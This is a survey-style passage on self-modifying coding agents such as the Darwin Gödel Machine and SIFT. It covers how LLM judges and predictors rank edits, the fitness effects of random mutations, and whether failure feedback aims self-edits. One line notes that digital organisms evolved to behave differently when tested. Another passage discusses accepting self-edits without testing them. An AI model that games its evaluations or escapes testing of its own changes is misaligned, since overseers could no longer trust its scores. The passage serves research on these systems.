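Past results make it much easier to predict which changes will help. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to rank untried changes to systems for training and running language models. Over five systems, its rank correlation with the real results averaged 0.51 without records of earlier experiments on the same system and 0.77 with them. On one system, making the model reason for longer raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records raised it to 0.89. A self-modifying agent's archive is such a record, although whether it also helps a model write better edits is a separate question.

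Some outcomes are much easier to predict than others. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a machine-learning program will print when it runs. The model caught every syntax error, since those are visible in the code, and did worst on programs that ran out of time. Predictions are therefore likely to be more useful for identifying some of the modified versions that won't work than for ranking those that will.

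It also helps to know which forecasts to trust. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts correctly predicted the results of natural-science experiments only about 20% of the time. But they were right on about 80% of the questions they considered predictable and about 5% of those they thought needed an experiment. The language models in that study could not tell the two kinds apart. But Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the model's stated confidence for machine-learning programs, so this ability may depend on the subject or the model.

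### What a judgement costs and what a test costs

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports the costs of two ways to evaluate a child, or new version, of a self-modifying coding agent. Writing a child cost about $0.12. Testing it on 50 programming exercises cost about $6 and took 2.6 hours of processor time, while asking a language model to compare its code with that of another version cost $0.044 and took about 15 seconds. The paper's system, SIFT, makes up to ten such comparisons for each child, which cost at most $0.44, or about a fourteenth of the price of the test.

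The judging model reads the full code of two versions and names the one more likely to perform better. It doesn't see the test tasks or any results. SIFT combines these verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Every version i has an unknown strength θ<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that the judge prefers version i to version j is

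P(i beats j) = θ<sub>i</sub> / (θ<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>j</sub>).

If one version has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the judge should prefer the first in three comparisons out of four. SIFT estimates the strengths that best explain all the verdicts so far, even if some contradict each other. A version that won all its comparisons would get infinite strength, so SIFT adds a small imaginary win for each side of every pair.

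The ranking influences which versions SIFT modifies next and which it tests first. SIFT can therefore start modifying a promising child before the child's test has finished. Versions still go through the 50-task test, and the search returns the one with the highest measured score.

The starting agent, running on the language model o3-mini, solved 14.2% of the 225 exercises in the Polyglot benchmark. SIFT raised this to 35.1% with a strong judge and to 29.8% without one. Three more runs with o3-mini scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The judge probably helped, but Fu and colleagues report only one score without it, and chance alone shifts a score of this size by about three points. The 225 exercises also include the 50 that guided the search, so the test was not fully held out.

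In a second experiment, on the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, the judge's top choice outperformed the highest-scoring version. During the judged search, the top scorer had solved 19 of 50 tasks and the judge's choice 18. When the researchers ran both three times on all 89 tasks, the judge's choice averaged 36.7% and the top scorer 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. From the code, the judge had detected that the top scorer's main new feature, a tool for checking its own work, was switched off by default. It had also detected that a rewritten tool started a fresh command line on every call, despite being described as keeping its earlier state. This comes from a single search, but it shows that reading code can reveal faults that a short test misses.

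The judge's accuracy also depends on how much of each version it is given. When Fu and colleagues gave it only the edits that led to each version, its ranking had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured scores. The correlation was 0.68 when they gave it the complete files.

### A predictor fitted to 96 edits

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried a far simpler forecaster. A standard tool turns the text of an edit into 1,536 numbers, and the predictor reduces these to eight random weighted sums, e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>8</sub>. It adds them to R, the parent's success rate, in a linear formula:

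predicted success rate = b + w<sub>0</sub>R + w<sub>1</sub>e<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>8</sub>e<sub>8</sub>.

To find the weights, each run made 96 edits to a small coding agent and measured every edited agent four times on 16 tasks. For edits not used to fit the weights, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success ranged from 0.18 to 0.34. Some of this weak correlation may reflect how good the agent was before the edit rather than what the edit did.

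Then, at each of the search's 24 steps, a language model wrote eight edits and the system ran only the one with the highest prediction. One baseline did the same using the parent's success rate alone. Another used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's parent-selection rule, which depends only on test results. The table shows average success rates on held-out tasks over 12 runs. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

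| Agent returned | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Best of the 96 measured edits | 85.1% | 60.6% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| Parent's success rate alone | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel rule | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Predictor | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

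The predictor has the highest average in every column, but some of its leads are tiny. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it beat the parent's rate alone by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.0. It beat the Huxley-Gödel rule by 1.9 points, but the interval runs from −0.9 to 4.7, so there may be no real difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval+, even the lead over the parent's rate could be due to chance. Darzi and colleagues give no intervals for Polyglot, but judging from the spread between runs, the leads of about five points over the parent's rate are probably real, while those over the Huxley-Gödel rule are again uncertain.

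In the first step of each search, all eight edits had the same parent, so this step tests only what the predictor had learned about the edits themselves. The edit the predictor chose at this step scored between 1.7 and 3.0 points higher than an arbitrary one in all four settings. On average, the arbitrary edits scored about the same as the starting agent.

All the methods had the same total budget, and measuring the 96 edits used to fit the predictor took about two thirds of it on Polyglot and nearly three quarters on HumanEval+. The rest was enough for 24 children, compared with 144 or 176 under the Huxley-Gödel rule. The predictor roughly matched that rule with far fewer children, but the search as a whole used no less of the budget.

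### Why a weak forecast can still save tests

A predictor whose estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual results is barely useful for judging a single edit. Given two edits, it picks the better one only about 60% of the time. It is more useful when there are many edits and only enough money to test a few.

Suppose an agent has written eight edits and each test costs $6. Testing all eight and keeping the best costs $48. Call the best edit's advantage over the average one 100%. Testing one edit at random costs $6 and gains nothing on average. If the edits' effects follow a bell curve, testing only the edit with the highest prediction also costs $6 but gains a share of that advantage equal to the correlation between predicted and actual effects, here 30%. Testing two random edits and keeping the better one gains 40% but costs $12. The weak predictor is therefore worth almost as much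 as a second test, provided the forecast is cheap. By the same rule, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the edit Opus 5.5 rates highest would gain about 70%.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured a saving of this kind. Their research agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step but ran only one. When it picked that program at random, its average score on 20 machine-learning tasks after 24 hours was 0.684. When a language model read the candidates and chose one, the score was 0.711. Running all 15 and keeping the best gave 0.748, not counting the extra time, so choosing by reading alone achieved about 40% of that gain. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised the score to 0.729, or about 70% of the gain. Both methods matched the final score of random choice in about 15 hours instead of 24.

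### The risk of screening out unusual edits

A forecaster that learned from past code may rank edits higher when they resemble that code. If it ranks a bad edit high, testing can expose the mistake, but a good edit ranked low may never be tested, so nobody finds out that the forecast was wrong. The Bing headline change, for example, almost went untested.

Fu and colleagues saw some of this bias. Their judge generally ranked conservative changes above ones that added new mechanisms. It ranked one version lower because its new method for recovering malformed edits might silently put an edit in the wrong place. Over four tests on 60 real bug reports, that version averaged 53.8%, and the one ranked above it averaged 50.4%. The gap could be due to chance, and the judge's objection may have been valid. The loose-matching editor had this kind of fault, which a benchmark can easily miss.

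A forecast based on similar past changes can also be too optimistic. Wang and colleagues compared their language model with a simple statistical method that predicts a change's effect from the most similar past changes. Variants of a training method called Muon had mostly helped on other systems, so the simple method predicted a gain on a new one. But that system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. The language model, which was given the system's description, predicted the decline almost exactly.

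Bansal and colleagues also report that every model predicted smaller changes than actually occurred. A forecaster with incomplete information should do this, because its best guess when unsure is close to the average. If the models had been perfectly calibrated, they would have understated the large changes even more.

The existing experiments provide little evidence about how forecasters treat truly new ideas, because they include so few. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 solutions from their research tasks by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Testing some randomly chosen edits is a practical safeguard, because it gives unusual edits a chance and shows how often the forecasts are wrong. SIFT does something similar when choosing parents, gradually lowering the chances of picking versions it has already used often.

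### Ranking edits for testing and accepting them untested

All these systems use forecasts mainly to decide what to run. A gate could go further and skip the run, accepting every edit that is forecast to help. The survey by Zhou and colleagues describes a general trade-off in which adopting a change early puts it to use sooner, but on less evidence. Ranking edits wrongly wastes a test or delays a good edit, but accepting a bad edit makes it part of the program that will write the next one.

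The share of false acceptances depends heavily on how many of the proposed edits are helpful. If a third of them help, as at Microsoft, then 90 edits include 30 helpful ones and 60 others. A gate whose forecaster is right 80% of the time about both kinds, which is close to Opus 5.5's result, accepts 24 of the helpful edits and 12 of the others, so a third of the accepted edits are false acceptances. If only one edit in ten helps, as at Netflix, that share rises to 69%.

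This may explain why ELITE could improve so much without task scores in its loop. If six in seven edits help, as in its first successful round, only 4% of the edits that the same forecaster accepts will be bad. As an agent improves and good edits become rarer, bad edits will make up a growing share of those that an unchanged forecaster accepts.

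## What random changes do to programs and organisms

Random edits are usually the least likely to help, so they give a baseline for premise 2, that most changes do not help. Biologists have measured the effects of random mutations for decades, and programmers have tried random edits on software since the 1950s.

### How often a mutation helps an organism

An organism's fitness is, roughly, how many descendants it leaves. Some mutations kill the organism, some reduce its fitness, some don't affect it and a few increase it. Biologists call the spread of these outcomes the *distribution of fitness effects*. *Epimutations*, a review, describes an idealised way to measure it, which is to put one randomly arising mutation into an otherwise unchanged organism, compare its fitness with that of an organism without the mutation, and repeat this for many mutations. This is impossible for most organisms,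 so biologists infer the distribution indirectly.

Viruses are an exception. *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* reports that 8–12% of mutations in the virus that causes dengue fever were lethal, 25–28% were harmful and 0.5–1.5% were beneficial. Most mutations, about 60–65%, had no effect that the researchers could detect.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reports the same broad pattern in large experiments on single genes: most mutations are neutral or slightly harmful, and few are beneficial. The proportions vary with the environment and the other mutations present. The average effect also tends to be worse when the starting organism is fitter.

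The share of mutations that count as neutral depends on how small an effect the experiment can detect. An earlier study of yeast estimated that only 0.1–1.8% of mutations have a discernible effect on fitness. By contrast, *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* estimates that only 6% of single-letter changes to yeast DNA have no effect on growth. Slight harm may become visible only over many generations. In *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift*, a protein went through repeated rounds of mutation and selection, and about 67% of the possible single-letter mutations that alter the protein proved harmful, including some that had seemed neutral.

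### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why large changes rarely help a well-adapted organism. His model represents an organism with n traits as a point in n-dimensional space. The best combination of traits is another point, at distance z, and fitness falls as that distance grows. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the best point.

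Let θ be the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction of the best point. The new distance z′ then follows from the law of cosines:

z′² = z² + r² − 2rz cos θ.

This is smaller than z² only if cos θ > r/(2z). In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the one that leads to the best point. The value of cos θ therefore follows a narrow bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The probability that a mutation helps is approximately

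P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an organism with 100 traits, this gives:

| Size of the change (r) | Poorly adapted (z = 10) | Well adapted (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 16% | 0% |

A change of size 0.5 helps the poorly adapted organism 40% of the time and the well-adapted one about 0.6% of the time. Very small changes help nearly half the time, but only slightly. The number of traits matters because a change that improves one trait usually disturbs others. If the well-adapted organism had only four traits, a change of size 0.5 would help it 34% of the time.

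A field experiment on thale cress, a small flowering plant, partly supports the model. Stearns, Zhou and Fenster (2025), in *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations*, used a chemical to cause mutations in two varieties, one poorly adapted to the site. The mutations had better effects on average in the poorly adapted variety, as the model predicts. But a substantial proportion were beneficial in both varieties, so helpful mutations are not always as rare as in the dengue virus.

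The model also fits the success rates of deliberate changes. Most of ELITE's first edits to a crude coding agent helped, while most ideas for Bing, which was already a mature product, did not.

Some types of mutation are more common than others, but the model assumes that mutations are equally likely to go in any direction. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) engineered strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that differed in which types they produced most often. Strains that mostly produced types rare in ordinary *E. coli* had access to more beneficial mutations. Strains that exaggerated the usual bias had up to ten times fewer, because *E. coli* had already acquired many of the beneficial mutations of those types as it evolved.

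### Friedberg's learning machine

Fisher's model is a reason to keep changes small in anything that already works well. But a small change to a program's text can have a large effect on its behaviour. Replacing `<` with `>` changes one character and may reverse every decision the program makes. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) calls this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills with steep sides. On difficult problems, a small change usually makes either no difference or a large one. When small changes make no difference, a search that relies on them has no indication of which change to try next.

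Richard Friedberg encountered this problem in one of the first attempts to improve a program by trial and error, published in 1958. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler machine that ran programs of 64 instructions. A typical task was to read two bits and output 1 only if both were 1. After each run, the system recorded whether the program had succeeded. At each of the 64 positions, it gradually favoured the instructions that had appeared most often in successful programs.

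The system solved some extremely simple problems, but according to Minsky it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Friedberg was also unimpressed. In an interview for the Harvard Crimson article *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he compared his progress to that of someone who had noticed that paper sticks to a comb and hoped to discover radio.

Minsky's main explanation was that Friedberg's system scored each instruction separately, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. The value of an instruction such as "add 1" depends on the instructions around it.

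In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried several modifications that brought the system's performance to only slightly worse than chance. They concluded that scoring instructions could help, because versions with scoring generally beat versions without it. Minsky replied that the modifications had only made the search more random, which brought its performance closer to chance. Splitting a problem into parts and solving them one after another was more successful, and did not involve scoring instructions.

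### AM and EURISKO

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program that invented mathematical concepts by modifying short definitions written in the programming language Lisp. AM did not choose its changes blindly. Rules of thumb, called heuristics, guided it towards promising concepts and judged whether the results were interesting. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, describes how AM started from a test of whether two lists are equal and arrived at numbers. In simplified form, the test looks like this:

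```
equal(a, b):
    if both lists are empty: return true
    if only one is empty: return false
    return first(a) == first(b) and equal(rest(a), rest(b))
```

Deleting `first(a) == first(b) and` leaves a function that tests only whether the lists have the same length. AM made a generalisation of this kind, then replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that all lists of the same length became identical. Lenat recognised these lists as numbers and named them. AM went on to define addition, multiplication and prime numbers.

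AM eventually stopped making useful discoveries, apparently because it could not invent heuristics for its new subjects. Lenat therefore built EURISKO, which could also modify heuristics. But he reported in his 1983 paper *EURISKO* that the kinds of edits that had worked on mathematical definitions almost always made good heuristics useless or harmful.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown traced AM's success to the way it represented concepts. Lisp has mathematical foundations, so a small edit to a short Lisp definition often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. Heuristics have no such connection to Lisp, so a heuristic written as one large block of Lisp code usually stops making sense when a piece is removed or replaced.

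Lenat solved this with a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, including slots for a quick test of whether it might apply, a fuller test of whether it does, and the action to take. Changing one slot usually produced a meaningful variant. In terms of Fisher's model, the language made the steps smaller without changing what the heuristics could express.

EURISKO then had some notable successes. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet that won the national championship of Traveller, a war game. Designing a single ship meant weighing some fifty factors, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). EURISKO was less successful at modifying itself. Lenat had stored its control code in a form it could edit, but its edits "always resulted in bugs". He blamed its poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

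Lenat and Brown's explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to establish why AM succeeded and failed. Haase proposed that AM also failed because the rule that produced numbers could not work on its own output, so AM used it only once. A program that keeps modifying itself must produce each result in a form that it can modify again.

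### Random edits that pass every test

Despite the mesa phenomenon, ordinary software tolerates many random edits. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made single random edits to 22 programs, copying, deleting or swapping statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled code. They edited only code that the tests execute, since changes elsewhere could not make a test fail. They treated edits that compiled to the same program as one edit. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed every test.

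Mutation testing is a standard way to check a set of tests. Developers deliberately introduce small changes into a program, and if the tests still pass, they usually conclude that the tests are too weak or that the change didn't affect behaviour. Schulte and colleagues argue that many of these surviving changes fit neither explanation, because the program behaves differently but still does what it is meant to do. For example, a sorting program can sort either half of a list first.

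To support this, they examined 35 edited versions of a simple sorting program that had passed its tests. All 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did unnecessary extra work. The researchers also compared programs with better and worse tests:

| Programs | Tests | Edits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting programs | Ten tests that run all the code | 26.7% |
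| Four research benchmarks | Thousands of tests per program | 29.8% |
| Fourteen real-world programs | Usually the project's own tests, running 38% of the code on average | 43.7% |
| One sorting program | Only a check that it compiles and runs without crashing | 84.8% |

The first two rows are good evidence that many random edits are harmless. The last row is weaker evidence because its test checked only for crashes. Only about 27% of edits to the same sorting program passed proper tests, so roughly two thirds of those that passed the crash check had broken the sorting. Exo's default check is weaker still, since it tests only whether a new version builds.

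Results for individual programs also varied with the tests. For the audio encoder oggenc, 22% of edits to the compiled code passed one set of tests and 72% passed another. Part of the difference may come from where the edits fell, since each set of tests runs different code.

Some edits that seem neutral are improvements. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 edited versions of each program that still passed its original tests. They then ran held-out tests for the planted bugs. Of the 55,000 versions, 207 (about 0.4%) had fixed a bug by accident. Together, these versions fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. The experiment did not measure how many versions had acquired new faults that the original tests missed, so it doesn't show whether such edits do more good than harm overall.

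Harmless edits can also accumulate. Starting from a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, the researchers made 250 rounds of random edits and kept only versions that passed the tests. The final programs still sorted correctly, and further edits were less likely to break them. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar trend in neural networks that copy themselves with errors. As the networks evolved, lethal mutations became less common. When mutations are frequent, a lineage that tolerates them can outcompete a fitter but more fragile one.

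### Errors that disappear before the output

William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, and colleagues found that errors introduced deep inside a program often disappear before they reach its output, which is one reason why so many edits have no visible effect. The errors disappear because many operations discard information. For example, `max(10, x)` returns 10 whether x is 3 or 7, so an error that changes x from 3 to 7 vanishes at that point. If each nested operation hid one error in five, about 11% of errors would get through 10 operations and 1% through 20.

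Code that handles unexpected failures can have a similar effect. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted faults into OpenStack, software for running cloud computing services. In part of the system, the error-handling code absorbed or contained many of them. But faults that didn't stop the program were more likely to spread to several components, because the program kept running long enough to pass on bad data.

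An error that doesn't affect the results on the test inputs is still in the code. If x later changes from 3 to 70, `max(10, x)` returns 70 and the error becomes visible. A later edit that removes the `max` would also expose the error, even if the edit itself was correct.

### Edits that are harmless alone and harmful together

Two edits interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let J(0) be the true quality of the original program, J(A) and J(B) its quality after edit A or edit B alone, and J(AB) its quality after both. The interaction is

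ε = J(AB) − J(A) − J(B) + J(0).

Biologists call this epistasis, and Li, Majic and Westmann describe it as pervasive in proteins. In software, it often arises when one part of a program backs up another:

```
clean(folder):
    if folder is "": return              # check 1
    delete_contents(folder)

delete_contents(folder):
    if folder is "": return              # check 2
    delete everything in "/work/" + folder
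```

Without checks 1 and 2, an empty folder name would make the last line delete everything in `/work/`. If only `clean` ever calls `delete_contents`, either check is enough to prevent this, so removing just one is harmless.

A coding agent that tidies up redundant code could reasonably propose either edit. A gate that tests each edit separately on the original program would accept both, even if its tests include an empty name. Running the program with both edits and an empty name would reveal the fault. Systems that combine parts of several children, such as ELITE, are therefore at particular risk if they don't test the combination. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 edits form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total.

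Two edits that each do harm alone can also improve a program together. Suppose a program stores a waiting time as 30 and passes it to a function that expects seconds. One edit stores the time in milliseconds, as 30,000, and another divides it by 1,000 before use. The first edit alone makes the program wait more than eight hours, and the second alone makes it wait only 0.03 seconds. With both, the program still waits 30 seconds, but developers can now set times more finely. A search that makes one edit at a time and discards every version that does worse would never reach this result.

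About 88% of the accidental repairs that Schulte and colleagues found left the faulty code alone and changed something elsewhere that stopped the bug from taking effect. If a later edit corrects the original bug, the earlier change may then compensate for an error that no longer exists and make the program wrong again.

### Where the comparison with organisms fails

Organisms do not read their own genomes, and mutations do not arise because they would be useful. A coding agent can read its code, notice that one check makes another redundant, and make both of the edits needed to switch from seconds to milliseconds at the same time. The success rate of random edits is therefore a baseline for language models rather than a prediction of how well they will do.

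Evolution also has no separate evaluator. Natural selection acts on how many descendants an organism leaves, while a gate acts only on a score. Even digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, have evolved to behave differently when they are being tested.

A population can survive the loss of many members, but one lethal edit destroys a program that has no copies. If 10% of mutations are lethal, as in the dengue virus, a population of thousands barely shrinks when one mutant dies. A program that edits itself in place with the same risk per edit has a 35% chance of surviving ten edits and a 0.5% chance of surviving 50. Keeping copies in an archive solves this problem for versions that fail to start, but it doesn't undo what a faulty version did while it was in use, such as deleting the files in `/work/`.

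## What changes written by language models do to the programs that make them

Before changing a program, a language model can read the code and study a task the program failed. Its edits might therefore be aimed, meaning that they tend to repair the failures that prompted them. A rising score doesn't show that the edits are aimed, because the score also rises when a search keeps the best of many unaimed edits.

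### Whether an edit repairs the failure that prompted it

Biologists once faced a similar question about bacteria. When a virus kills most of a culture, a few resistant cells survive. Contact with the virus might have made them resistant, or they might have been resistant already. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many small cultures separately and then exposed them all to a virus. If contact caused the resistance, the cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors. Instead the numbers varied widely, because in a few cultures a resistant mutant had happened to arise early and had left many descendants. The mutations had therefore arisen before the virus made them useful.

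Rong He applied the same idea to the Darwin Gödel Machine in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* The system often starts a change by randomly picking a task that the parent agent failed. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reads the record of the failed attempt and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent then edits the agent code to make it. Because the choice is random, the parent's other failed tasks serve as a comparison group. If the edits are aimed at the chosen task, or target, children should solve it more often than the others.

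Logs in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository show no sign that modifications are more likely to fix the failed task they target than the parent's other failures. If a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves four of them, the target has a 10% chance of being among those four when targeting has no effect. Adding up these chances over the 145 modifications suitable for the test, from six runs, gives 16.4 repaired targets expected by chance. The children repaired 12. They solved 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0).

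Ordinary significance tests can mislead here, because the system's earlier results affect which parents and tasks it picks later. Rong He therefore used a test based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets a fraction λ of the current total on each target being repaired. If q is the chance of repair by luck, each bet multiplies the total by

1 + λ(1 − q) if the child repairs the target, and 1 − λq if it does not.

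If the target has no influence, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. Reaching £20 would therefore be good evidence of aim. The gambler finished with an average of 15 pence across 20 values of λ. A simpler version of the test had an 89% chance of detecting an eight-point advantage for the target, so the test would probably have detected a large effect but could have missed a small one.

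The system's design partly explains the result. The system instructs o1 to propose an improvement that is not specific to the failed task, and the coding agent that makes the change isn't given the failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of overwriting whole files. The proposal was sensible, but almost any failure could have prompted it. The test also can't detect an edit that removes a cause shared by all the failures, because such an edit repairs the targeted failure no more often than the others. The result therefore doesn't show that the feedback was useless.

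On SWE-bench, the system sometimes replaces the failed task with a goal written by its designers, such as to stop submitting empty answers. Every child that had this goal and completed at least 50 test tasks submitted fewer empty answers than its parent, but this comparison leaves out children that completed fewer tasks. Another goal, to stop running out of space for the model's input, produced a child that completed at least 50 tasks in only 18% of attempts, compared with 40% for other prompts. Over all attempts, neither goal clearly raised the chance of getting a working child with the intended improvement.

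### Seven tasks repaired and six broken

In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. Over 39 edits, the score rose by an average of 1.1 points per edit, about one standard error from zero. The standard deviation across edits was 7.2 points.

Some of that variation is noise, since the same agent can get a different score when it repeats a test. In another run, score changes from parent to child had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points. If all of that was noise, the real effects in the main run had a standard deviation of about √(7.2² − 3.3²) = 6.4 points.

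The best score in the main run still rose from 20% to 50%, and selection could explain the rise. Among five edits whose effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best beats the parent by about seven points on average. If the search finds that edit and builds on it, a few such steps add up to a large gain. Rong He simulated three SWE-bench runs 2,000 times each, with edits whose true effects averaged zero. The simulations used each run's own viability rate, estimated spread of effects and selection rules.

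| Run | Highest score, simulated (median and 5–95% range) | Highest score, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves, with an archive | 51% (37–65%) | 50% |
| The first agent edits all its descendants | 44% (31–59%) | 39% |
| The latest working version is always the next parent | 24% (23–27%) | 23% |

The simulation shows that selecting among edits with no average benefit is enough to produce the observed rise, but it does not show that the rise happened this way. Its inputs come from the same runs it reproduces, so the agreement is not an independent prediction, and other explanations could fit equally well.

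These edits also differ from random ones, even though their average effect is zero. In the simulation, about half of the working edits help, whereas random edits to ordinary software rarely do. The language model may contribute by producing many different changes that work, even if it can't tell which will help.

The run in the last row is the best evidence about the average edit, because every working child replaced its parent regardless of score. Its score started at 20% and never rose above 23.3% in 80 attempts. If working edits had added more than about half a percentage point each on average, the score would probably have climbed higher.

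### Editing its own code or a descendant's

The system did better when each agent edited itself than when the first agent edited all its descendants. Its developers attributed this to compounding, arguing that a better coding agent also writes better edits. But the logs don't show that better parents produced larger gains. If anything, the average gain shrank by 2.1 points every ten generations during the main run.

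The clearer difference was in viability, the share of attempts that gave a working agent:

| Who edits | SWE-bench, first half of run | SWE-bench, second half | SWE-bench, whole run | Polyglot, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent edits itself | 43% | 55% | 49% | 75% |
| The first agent edits all descendants | 42% | 23% | 33% | 23% |

The first agent became less reliable as its descendants' code grew more different from its own. Self-editing agents kept producing working children at a higher rate, perhaps because selection favoured agents that could safely edit their own code. Rong He compares this to the way evolving organisms come to tolerate mutations. The benefit is limited, since raising the rate from 43% to 100% would give only 2.3 times as many working children. Each benchmark also had only one run of each kind, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

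### Aimed repairs that lowered the score

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the failure affects the code only through a general proposal. Rong He tested a more direct route by having Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, revise its own written instructions. The model answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short "playbook". It then received one question it had got wrong, with its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the playbook. The experiment used two starting playbooks, a sound one and one that also contained three planted errors, such as a rule to round the results of arithmetic to the nearest ten.

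This time the edits fixed the failures that prompted them more often than they fixed other failures. Revised versions of the sound playbook fixed 52% of the failures that had prompted the edits and 27% of the others, compared with 61% and 24% for the playbook with planted errors. Yet revising the sound playbook lowered the overall score by 19.0 points on average, and only four of 27 revised versions scored higher than the version they came from. Revising the faulty playbook raised the score by 5.4 points, and 21 of 28 revised versions scored higher.

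To see how an aimed edit can do so much harm, let p be the parent's success rate, a the share of its failures that the edit repairs and b the share of its correct answers that the edit breaks. The change in score is

a(1 − p) − bp,

which is positive only if a/b > p/(1 − p).

| | Sound playbook | Playbook with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's success rate, p | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Failures repaired, a | 28% | 25% |
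| Correct answers broken, b | 31% | 11% |
| Actual a/b | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Lowest a/b that avoids a loss | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The repair rates were almost the same, but edits to the sound playbook broke nearly three times the share of correct answers, and there were more correct answers to break. By the same formula, good programs are hard to improve. At a success rate of 95%, an edit must repair failures at 19 times the rate it breaks correct answers to break even.

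The revisions mostly damaged the form of the answers. Both playbooks included instructions to keep the reasoning short and to finish with a line beginning "Answer:". Of the answers broken by revisions to the sound playbook, 58% ran out of space, used another format or had no answer line, and the other 42% were different answers. A model told to improve the sound playbook had no faulty rule to remove and usually rewrote everything, keeping the line about length and format in 9 of 27 cases. With the faulty playbook, it mostly changed the suspect rule and kept that line in 24 of 28 cases.

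Versions derived from the sound playbook lost 4.9 points on average if they kept the line and 26.0 if they rewrote it. The comparison was not randomised, so the versions that rewrote the line may have been worse in other ways too. When Rong He allowed longer responses and accepted other answer formats, the average loss shrank from 19.0 to 9.8 points, so about half of it came from strict scoring. People might not mind an unusual format, but a program that reads the answers automatically would fail.

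The model also misdiagnosed some failures. One planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" when the test expected "5". None of the 12 revisions that followed such a failure fixed the problem. In six cases the model attributed the failure to not following the rule, although it had followed it exactly, and two revisions made the rule stricter. It did better with the rounding rule, which five of six revisions limited to questions that asked for rounding.

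### Protecting the answer format

A second study put the instructions about length and format outside the part that the model could edit, and measured the results on 240 held-out questions. Qwen3-4B's revisions of the sound playbook now lowered the score by 0.2 to 1.0 points on average, and its revisions broke only 5–7% of correct answers. Protecting the instructions probably explains much of the improvement, but not necessarily all of it, because the two studies also differed in other ways, including the structure of the playbook.

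This study also ran a stricter test of aim, which kept the target failure the same and varied which failure the model was shown. Qwen3-4B's repair rate was 20 percentage points higher when it was shown the target failure than when it was shown another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the difference was seven points and could be due to chance.

Limiting each edit to one section of the playbook didn't reliably make it safer. It slightly reduced the damage for Qwen3-4B and increased it for Phi-4-mini. But knowing where to edit helped with repairs. When shown an unrelated failure, Qwen3-4B repaired 8% of the held-out failures caused by the planted rounding rule if it could rewrite the whole playbook, and 65% if it could edit only the section on arithmetic.

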